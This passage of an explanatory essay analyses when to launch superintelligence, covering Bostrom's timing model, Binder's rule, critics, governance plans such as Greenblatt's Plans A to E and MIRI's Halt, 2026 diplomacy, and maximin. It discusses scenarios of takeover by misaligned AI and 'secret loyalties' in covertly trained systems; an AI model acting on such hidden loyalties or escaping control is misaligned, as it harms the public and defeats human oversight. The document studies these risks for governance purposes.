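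*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if that comes out negative. Some of the resulting waits are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
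| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in the top right cell as well. A reader who rebuilt the model, in the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, spotted the misprint, and the formula gives 31.4.)

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour a fairly early launch. Fast research soon removes the danger, while slow research barely lowers the risk as people die waiting. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best policy is to launch as soon as it is below 69 percent. Long waits are best when research speed is between these extremes or when the starting risk is extreme. If the risk starts at 99 percent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

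The same reader worried that a population which cares only about itself would put off the launch forever, because each year's population would repeat the calculation and again decide to wait a few years. This doesn't follow from the model, because the rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls towards that level. Bostrom does see a danger of endless postponement if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

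That preference varies a lot with age. Take a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. On this formula, someone with eight years left should accept any risk below 54 percent, and so should want a launch today. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is down to 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should tend to prefer earlier dates, and that a government which gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore hurry more. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He argues that people's low expectations of old age come mostly from illness and loneliness, which the medicine would remove.

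### Impatience and caution

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year of life worth 3 percent less than the one before. This shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. The break-even probability for launching now instead of never falls from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

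Better quality of life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the optimal wait. If life becomes twice as good and the discount rate stays at 3 percent, the wait falls from 2.6 years back to zero. But if the risk is falling by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent, because a short wait would improve the odds of reaching that future by more than deaths during the wait would reduce them. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

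Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death, even though the gamble leaves their expected life-years unchanged. So he replaces years with a quantity that grows more slowly, roughly years to the power 0.74, an exponent in the middle of the range health economists have estimated. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, rather than 35 times. In the case with doubled quality and a 3 percent discount rate, this makes the waits somewhat longer. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, the best wait is 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and 8.4 years instead of 6.7 for a starting risk of 50 percent. After 8.4 years, the risk of killing everyone is still about 21 percent.

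This is a mild form of caution. Someone with these preferences would turn down the coin toss but would accept a 39 percent chance of immediate death for a 61 percent chance of doubling the rest of their life. Many people would refuse that too. The estimates also come from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value living for many centuries. If they valued 1,400 years only one and a half times as much as 40, the break-even probability would be back at 33 percent.

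### A short pause at the end

Alignment research probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after developers have an AGI-capable system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. He models this with a moderate rate of progress until AGI is possible, followed by four stages. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year for one year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first two stages together cut the risk roughly in half.

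In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then, the best pause after reaching it is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 20 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent and 3 years for 80 percent. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the risk at launch is about 15 percent. Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up the approach to AGI, and summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best plan is then to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

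The length of these pauses comes almost directly from the assumed length of the stages. Three-quarters of the pauses in his table of eight scenarios are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the first, second and third stages end. If the period of fast progress lasted four years, the best pause would often be about four years. So the model supports pausing for as long as fast progress lasts, but contains no evidence about how long that is. The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so that a dangerous system does no harm while researchers study it. Someone who doubts either assumption has much less reason to hurry towards AGI.

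Weaker AI systems could also change the death rate during a pause. Pauses should be shorter if these systems have already made the world more dangerous, and longer if they have already produced good anti-ageing medicine, because fewer people would die waiting. If AGI is available now, the initial risk is 80 percent and the third stage is slow, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates. If death rates dropped at once to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate of 1.5 percent.

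His last refinement adds safety testing. Decision-makers don't know the risk at the start, so they treat seven levels between 1 and 99 percent as equally likely. Every time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and update their beliefs based on the result. A test run before any safety work would lower the expected risk from 50 to about 20 percent if the system passed, and raise it to about 80 percent if it failed. The best policy is then to launch once the test results are good enough, rather than on a date set in advance.

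In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10 percent yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but people are still better off because they wait less. Bostrom acknowledges that such tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones but usually can't tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. This matters because the risk at many of his best launch points is in this range. The tests are also worthless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

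### Counting people who do not exist yet

The calculation above changes if future generations count. Bostrom himself counted them in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Humanity's descendants could flourish for billions of years, so a delay of even ten million years would lose less than one percent of the total value. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, the 170,000 daily deaths are still terrible, but they should have almost no effect on the decision.

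A delay can still be too long, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Damon Binder built this into a simple model in 2021. He assumed that a successful launch secures humanity's future, that a failed one ends it, and that the only goal is to maximise the chance of success. Each year of waiting improves the odds of a safe launch but exposes the world to a background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes such as engineered pandemics. Binder's rule is to wait as long as the proportional yearly gain in safety is larger than the background hazard, and to launch when the two are equal. More exactly, the gain that counts is in the probability of a successful launch. If the AI risk falls at a constant rate *r* and the background hazard is *h*, the launch should come when the risk reaches

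*x*\* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

Binder's formula is nearly the same as Bostrom's. If the tiny *m*₁ is left out of Bostrom's, the only difference is that Binder uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an individual dies. Bostrom's hazard is 2.5 percent, and Binder's example uses 0.1 percent. If the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's rule allows a launch at a risk of 19 percent and Binder's only at about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, this means waiting 8 months under Bostrom's rule and 29 years under Binder's.

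Binder also points out that a government fearing for its own survival, perhaps because it expects a nuclear war, will use a higher hazard than is right for humanity as a whole. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, it should launch once the risk from launching is below about 9 percent. If a new safety technique cut that risk from 20 percent to 5, the government would launch even though humanity would do better if it waited. The technique might therefore increase the danger of extinction by prompting the launch.

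*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives a similar condition, that delay reduces the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all other such risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. War, or unused computing power that builds up during the delay, could also make the AI risk rise instead of fall. Binder's formula doesn't cover that case, in which waiting would be a mistake.

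In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a planner who cares about total welfare and decides how many years to run a technology that makes the economy grow much faster but could kill everyone in any given year. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare while being alive becomes more valuable.

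How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer, and the total chance of extinction is about 33 percent. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that welfare has a ceiling, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with people 1.6 times richer and a total risk of about 4 percent. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so economics alone leaves a very wide range of answers. Bostrom points out that the tolerable risk rises a great deal if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. This makes sense because longer lives don't run into the same ceiling as more consumption.

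### What the critics dispute

Most of the published criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns its moral basis. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that life-years, even adjusted for quality, leave out much of what ordinary people want, including their children's happiness, the world's survival and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thinks that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, and that the two might roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he has not done. This is a large concession, because people alive now have that wish.

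Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the analysis to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also complained that the paper's most quotable sentences, such as its comparison of a launch to risky surgery, leave out the condition that only existing people count.

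Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral view, which could have a share of the votes in a "moral parliament" of several. He also thinks that governments come closer to this view than to the impersonal one, since they spend far more on present citizens than on climate change or nuclear waste, and they leave debts to their successors. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is surely right, since any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until death.

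A commenter on Bostrom's side cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people, when asked without prompting, did not think human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. But more people did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

We can estimate how giving some weight to future people changes the best launch date without settling exactly how much they matter. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reader who rebuilt the model assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, this assumption lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people can still expect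 about 1,000 years of life each. Under the same assumption, every case in the first table calls for waiting at least four years. The method is crude because it makes people sacrifice the same share even where waiting doesn't reduce the risk.

Weighting future generations against people alive now gives a similar answer. If the survival of all future generations together counts for as much as the 1,400 years that everyone alive now stands to gain, the best wait in the same case is about 7 years, ignoring background extinction. If it counts for ten times as much, the best wait is about 28 years. So launching almost at once is best only for people who give the future very little weight.

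Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certain death of a random 97 percent of people for the benefit of the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares about future generations should think the first even worse, since nobody might be left to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only where life expectancy stops rising, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He also said that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a risky technology. These replies are fair, but they imply that expected life-years cannot decide the matter without other moral principles.

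Several other readers called the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it partly for illustration. But he pointed out that in the models with discounting and risk aversion, launching immediately isn't always best even if people could live for a billion years. A better criticism is that a successful launch might not benefit everyone. If only 3,000 billionaires got the long lives, average life expectancy would rise by about five hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

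Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom includes this only as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is, although he discusses rates of safety progress at length. In his replies, he agreed that a slower schedule would be justified if longevity medicine improved or if people's brains could be preserved until medicine can revive them. But he noted that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone has signed up for brain preservation.

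Some readers also objected that the model leaves out the worst outcomes. It counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, but lock-in could leave billions of people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good, the break-even probability of failure would fall from 97 to 65 percent. That is still high, so this objection weakens the result less than the one about future generations, unless the bad lives are much worse than the good lives are good.

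### Which inputs decide the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each one matters. It starts from Bostrom's simplest timing model, with an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, and applies the formulas above.

| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| The initial risk is 5 percent | none |
| The initial risk is 50 percent | 9.4 years |
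| The risk falls by only 1 percent a year | none |
| The risk falls by 50 percent a year | 2.6 years |
| Success brings a billion years of life | 5 months |
| Success brings 60 years of life | 10.8 years |
| A 3 percent discount rate | 2.6 years |
| Future generations count as much as the gain to people now alive | 7 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a background hazard of 1 percent a year | 8 years |
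| Only humanity's survival counts, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year | 29 years |

Most of the refinements in Bostrom's paper move the optimal date by a few years at most. The date depends more on the initial risk, on whether success brings a long life or only a somewhat longer one, and on whether the danger of waiting is that individuals die or that humanity goes extinct. Alignment research can't settle the last question, which is partly a moral choice and partly a forecast about pandemics, wars and other dangers.

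The same rate of safety progress can support opposite policies. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice under Bostrom's simplest model is to launch immediately. Under Binder's rule, with the same figures and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best choice is to wait about 170 years. The long moratorium that MIRI proposes makes sense under the second set of assumptions but looks disastrous under the first.

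## How are whole governance plans compared by expected value?

Bostrom and Binder both imagine a decision-maker who can launch superintelligence or wait at will. Real governments don't have that power. A president who wants a ten-year delay needs China to agree to it, and a researcher who wants one has to persuade the president. A plan that would have the best results if adopted may therefore be a poor one to pursue, because it may never be adopted.

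Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to bring about a plan succeeds, *R* the conditional risk of catastrophe with the plan in place, and *F* the risk after a failed attempt. Whoever pursues the plan then faces an overall risk of

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If *B* is the risk when nobody makes the attempt, the attempt helps only if

*p* > (*F* − *B*) / (*F* − *R*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of success, which is zero if failure does no damage and rises as failure gets worse. Analysts can include benefits by replacing the risk of each outcome with its value. The formula does not include the risk that a plan fails to last once it is in place.

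In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent on the present course, and a movement has enough money and people for one campaign, either for binding safety rules on AI companies or for a Halt.

| Choice | Chance of success | Risk after success | Risk after failure | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | – | – | – | 40% |
| Campaign for safety rules | 60% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
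| Campaign for a Halt | 10% | 5% | 42% | 38.3% |

A Halt carries a fifth of the risk that the rules do, but campaigning for the rules lowers the overall risk by 9 points, compared with less than 2 for a Halt campaign. The Halt campaign would need about a 30 percent chance of success to lower the risk by as much.

The answer depends heavily on the risk after a failed campaign. If failure slowed down only the careful companies and left the risk at 50 percent, the overall risk of campaigning for a Halt would be 45.5 percent, which is worse than doing nothing. But a failed campaign might also leave behind inspectors, records of who owns which chips, and officials who understand the problem. If these lowered the risk after failure to 33 percent, the overall risk would be 30.2 percent, and campaigning for a Halt would be the best choice even with a one in ten chance of success.

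### Greenblatt's five plans

A single researcher or small organisation has little influence over whether a whole plan succeeds, so it is more useful for them to estimate how much their own work changes the overall risk. To get the overall risk, the probability of each situation the world might end up in is multiplied by the risk in that situation, and the results are added. Work can lower this total by shifting probability towards safer situations or by reducing the risk within a likely one. Moving one percentage point of probability from a situation with a 40 percent risk to one with a 5 percent risk lowers the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in a situation with a 50 percent chance of arising lowers it by 0.5 points.

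In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks five plans by how much political will they need and how much time they leave for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to control.

| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI advance slowly under control |
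| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety during the lead |
| C | The leading AI company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | Very little support inside the company | A small team with limited computing power | Get research out of the AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

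A handoff is the point at which people turn further safety work over to AI systems that they trust, or hope they can trust.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Moving one point of probability from E to A would therefore save 0.68 points of risk, which is a lot for one point. He still concludes, after weighing how probable and how risky each plan's circumstances are, that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D. This gives staff and leaders at AI companies a critical role. The conclusion makes sense if Plan A needs events that a few researchers can do little to bring about, while a small safety team at a company could make a visible difference to what happens there. For example, if Plan D had a 40 percent chance of describing the real situation, work that cut the risk in it by two points would save 0.8 points overall. (The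 40 percent and the two points are invented.)

The comparison covers only takeover by misaligned AI and leaves out war, misuse and lock-in, which make up at least half of the criteria in Barnett and Scher's table. An international deal strong enough for Plan A could carry some risk of lock-in, and a lead secured by the US government under Plan B could frighten China. Greenblatt's figures can't show whether the plans would rank in the same order if these harms were included.

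Greenblatt's two estimates can also be used in the timing models. If time alone explained the difference between Plan E and Plan A, the risk would have to fall by about 21 percent a year for ten years to get from 75 to 7 percent. At that rate and starting risk, the best wait is almost nine years even in Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only people alive today. The comparison is rough, because Plan A also involves much more investment and cooperation, and a takeover might not kill everyone. But it suggests that someone who shares Greenblatt's estimates could prefer Plan A without caring about future generations. The disagreement is about whether to spend effort on Plan A.

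### Why MIRI works on the Halt anyway

Barnett and Scher explain their focus on the Halt in similar terms, combining how likely they think each scenario is with how much they expect work in it to reduce the risk. They accept that some work on other strategies is useful but don't expect it to reduce the risk substantially.

The dispute with Greenblatt is therefore largely about what a few months of safety work at a racing company can achieve. Suppose a Plan D situation has a 50% chance of arising. If a good team could cut the risk in that situation by five percentage points, it would lower the overall risk by 2.5 points. If alignment takes decades of research, as Barnett and Scher think it may, the team might cut the risk by only 0.2 points, which would lower the overall risk by 0.1. Someone who believes the lower figure should put nearly all their effort into making a Halt more likely, even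 if they can raise its probability by only one point.

Their reasoning still depends on a Halt being attainable, which an appendix to their paper divides into two assumptions. The political assumption is that enough countries could agree on a coordinated, long-term Halt, and the technical one is that governments could enforce it, for instance by controlling chips, monitoring compliance and restricting certain kinds of AI research. Barnett and Scher call feasibility the most important of the assumptions on which readers may disagree with them, but they don't estimate how likely either part is to hold. This omission matters because a Halt could plausibly have a 2 percent or a 30 percent chance, and the invented example above comes out differently for each.

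The Off Switch is a partial answer because governments can support it without committing to a Halt, and it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. In the formula, pushing for the Off Switch has a higher chance of success than pushing for an immediate Halt, and it would still have more benefit if a Halt never happens.

Barnett and Scher also have less reason than the Convergence Analysis researchers to fear that the leaders would lose their head start if a Halt failed. They assume that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would cause extinction whether the US or China built it. A lead is then of little use except to give the leaders time to stop. A failed Halt would look much worse to a reader who thinks the US could align its system and China would not try.

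Barnett, Scher and two co-authors have since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They acknowledge that it would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider it worth pursuing because they think racing is more dangerous. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They add that the political will does not yet exist. Governments may therefore become more willing to stop AI development just as stopping it gets harder.

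Other researchers propose a milder deal that accepts more risk in exchange for a better chance of agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal also called Plan A, distinct from Greenblatt's. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan centres on a slowdown that the US and China would agree on and verify. Kokotajlo considers it the least bad plan he knows of and thinks the economy could still double in size every year during the slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government would presumably find that easier to accept than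 a moratorium lasting decades. Kokotajlo is proposing the plan, not predicting that it will be adopted, so his preference for it gives no estimate of *p*.

### One Western project or several?

Greenblatt and MIRI agree that strong international cooperation would be safer than a race between companies. For some other pairs of plans, analysts can't tell which would be safer, even assuming governments could easily adopt either. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached this conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares one merged project with several on racing, security and concentration of power. Their question is narrower than whether the US should seek dominance, since a merged project could have other aims.

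A merger would remove most of the racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain is smaller than it first appears, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition is also useful, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on racing with China is harder to judge. The bigger the American lead, the less the US needs to hurry at the dangerous stage, so speeding up early could leave time for a pause later. Pooling the West's chips would probably speed up development. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the US, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would also be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. And if the government created the project to beat China, its leaders would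 find it politically difficult to pause, however large their lead.

The effect of a merger on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be stronger, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would be more likely to keep models from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

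The only effect with a clear direction is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival able to expose malpractice or offer the public comparable AI. It would also work closely with the US government, because it would answer to a single president. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, where someone covertly trains AI systems to serve a particular person or group. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice without anyone having planned it.

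A government could limit this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by restricting what the project may do with its money. But a powerful project could get these policies reversed more easily than it could get rid of a competitor.

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They expect China to respond by racing harder, which would cancel much of the benefit, and they think the government could regulate and protect several companies. They say they could be wrong if regulation fails, if securing many companies proves impossible, or if China lacks the chips to keep up.

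The tentative verdict also depends on how large the risks are before any merger. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent and say that they haven't modelled the trade-off. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth and add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the takeover risk is 8 percent, the merger lowers it by only 1.6 points, which is less than the risk it adds. If the takeover risk is 50 percent, the merger lowers it by 10 points, which is twice the risk it adds. Two people who accept every argument about racing, security and power could therefore still give opposite advice because their estimates of takeover risk differ.

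Some supporters of a merger say that it will happen anyway, so governments should do it early and well. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it is inevitable. Rising training costs tend to reduce the number of projects, but a second project can still pay for itself if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. A leader that pulls far ahead by automating its research could become the only project, but governments could require it to sell rivals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

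They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between the arrangements. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly or a well-supervised institution, and several projects could face effective rules or useless ones. This favours work that helps whether there is one project or several, such as better security and methods for detecting secret loyalties. It also makes it less likely that choosing the right arrangement could make up for a weak government, because both depend on the government being competent.

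### How much political will is there?

The evidence on *p* for the more ambitious plans comes mostly from recent government actions. Politicians talk about AI more than they used to. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the main week of the 2026 UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

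On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop it within a year. He was calling for discussions to begin, and he leaves office at the end of December. He said the aim was not to stop innovation, but he also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". A government that took this literally would need a way to stop a developer who went too fast, and the Off Switch is meant to provide one.

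Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. That would let Barbados stop using a dangerous model, but other countries and companies could still build one.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched two weeks earlier, contains firmer promises. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Governments and companies promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about incidents. These are components of an Off Switch, but the companies would control the shutdown mechanisms themselves. The text has no provisions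 on chips and no deadlines, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies as signatories on the first day, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day the Dutch government's list included Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Stanciuc reported on 10 November that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. A Halt or a verified slowdown would be worth little without the US and China, so 18 signatures that don't include theirs are very weak evidence of how likely either is.

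When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). People who oppose a Halt often argue that China would never agree to one. Xi's position is some evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. The summit produced an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a war, but it does not slow the AI race.

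The US and Chinese leaders may have gone further when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article from the small financial-news site BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports that Trump expressed strong interest in superintelligence without defining it, and that the US tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. If the article is right, the US is still trying to widen its lead while it negotiates, as it would under a National Project.

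AI companies are divided as well. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Trump played down the risk in the same month that these calls were growing, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

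None of this is a binding limit on AI development anywhere. The politics of late 2026 look closer to Greenblatt's Plan C, in which safety depends on what the leading companies choose to do, than to his Plan A. A low estimate of *p* for a Halt in the next year or two seems right.

That could change after a serious accident. The LessWrong post *plan a by ai 2040*, which discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal, predicts with low confidence that alarming events will increase to roughly the level needed to scare governments into such a deal. It also argues that the deal would be weakest at the start and grow more stable as AI became better at helping to enforce it.

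If alarms matter this much, a single figure for *p* leaves out how strongly the chance of a Halt depends on them. Suppose the chance of a Halt is 5 percent without a frightening accident and 30 percent after one, and that the chance of such an accident is 20 percent. The overall chance is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent, and six of those ten points come from cases with an accident. Most of the value of working on a Halt would then come from having treaty drafts, inspection methods and chip records ready for an accident that may never happen. However, a frightened government might respond by taking over its AI companies and racing harder. Some of the preparation would still be useful then, since Barnett and Scher expect work on limiting the spread of AI technology and tracking each country's AI capabilities to help a National Project as well as a Halt.

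## What does maximin say when every option could end in extinction?

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Unlike comparing governance plans by expected value, it doesn't require estimates of how likely each plan is to succeed or how dangerous the world would be afterwards. The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decision-making around this idea in the 1940s. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, recalls that maximin and similar rules were the prevailing answer to uncertainty for about a decade, until theorists noticed how often they lead to unacceptable choices. Maximising expected utility then became the dominant approach. Expected utility is expected value with each outcome scored by how much the person choosing wants it.

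Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, can't rank Barnett and Scher's four scenarios. Extinction is possible under all four, so their worst outcomes are equally bad.

### How the rule works and where it fails

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) illustrates maximin with a choice between three actions by someone who doesn't know which of three circumstances holds. Depending on the circumstances, one action loses $700, gains $800 or gains $1,200. Another loses $800, gains $700 or gains $1,400. The safest gains $500, $600 or $800. Under maximin the person takes the safest action, because the others could lose money. The likelihood of the losses makes no difference, so the person would pass up a probable $1,400 even if the chance of a loss were one in a million.

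Harsanyi thought this absurd. In his example, someone in New York gets two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of leaving is death, so under maximin the person has to stay, however safe flying is. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge. A sensible rule would give a disaster less influence as it becomes less likely, but under maximin a one in a billion chance counts as much as a 50% chance. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well.

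Rawls himself gave an example of this kind of difficulty. One option pays either nothing or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is a million and the payments are in dollars, maximin selects the second option, which guarantees only a ten-thousandth of a cent, over the first, which could pay a million dollars.

### When worst cases should decide

Rawls wanted maximin for one special purpose. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their place. He wrote that the rule is not in general a suitable guide under uncertainty, and described the situations in which it is plausible:

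1. The people choosing don't know the probabilities, or know them very insecurely.
2. They care very little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

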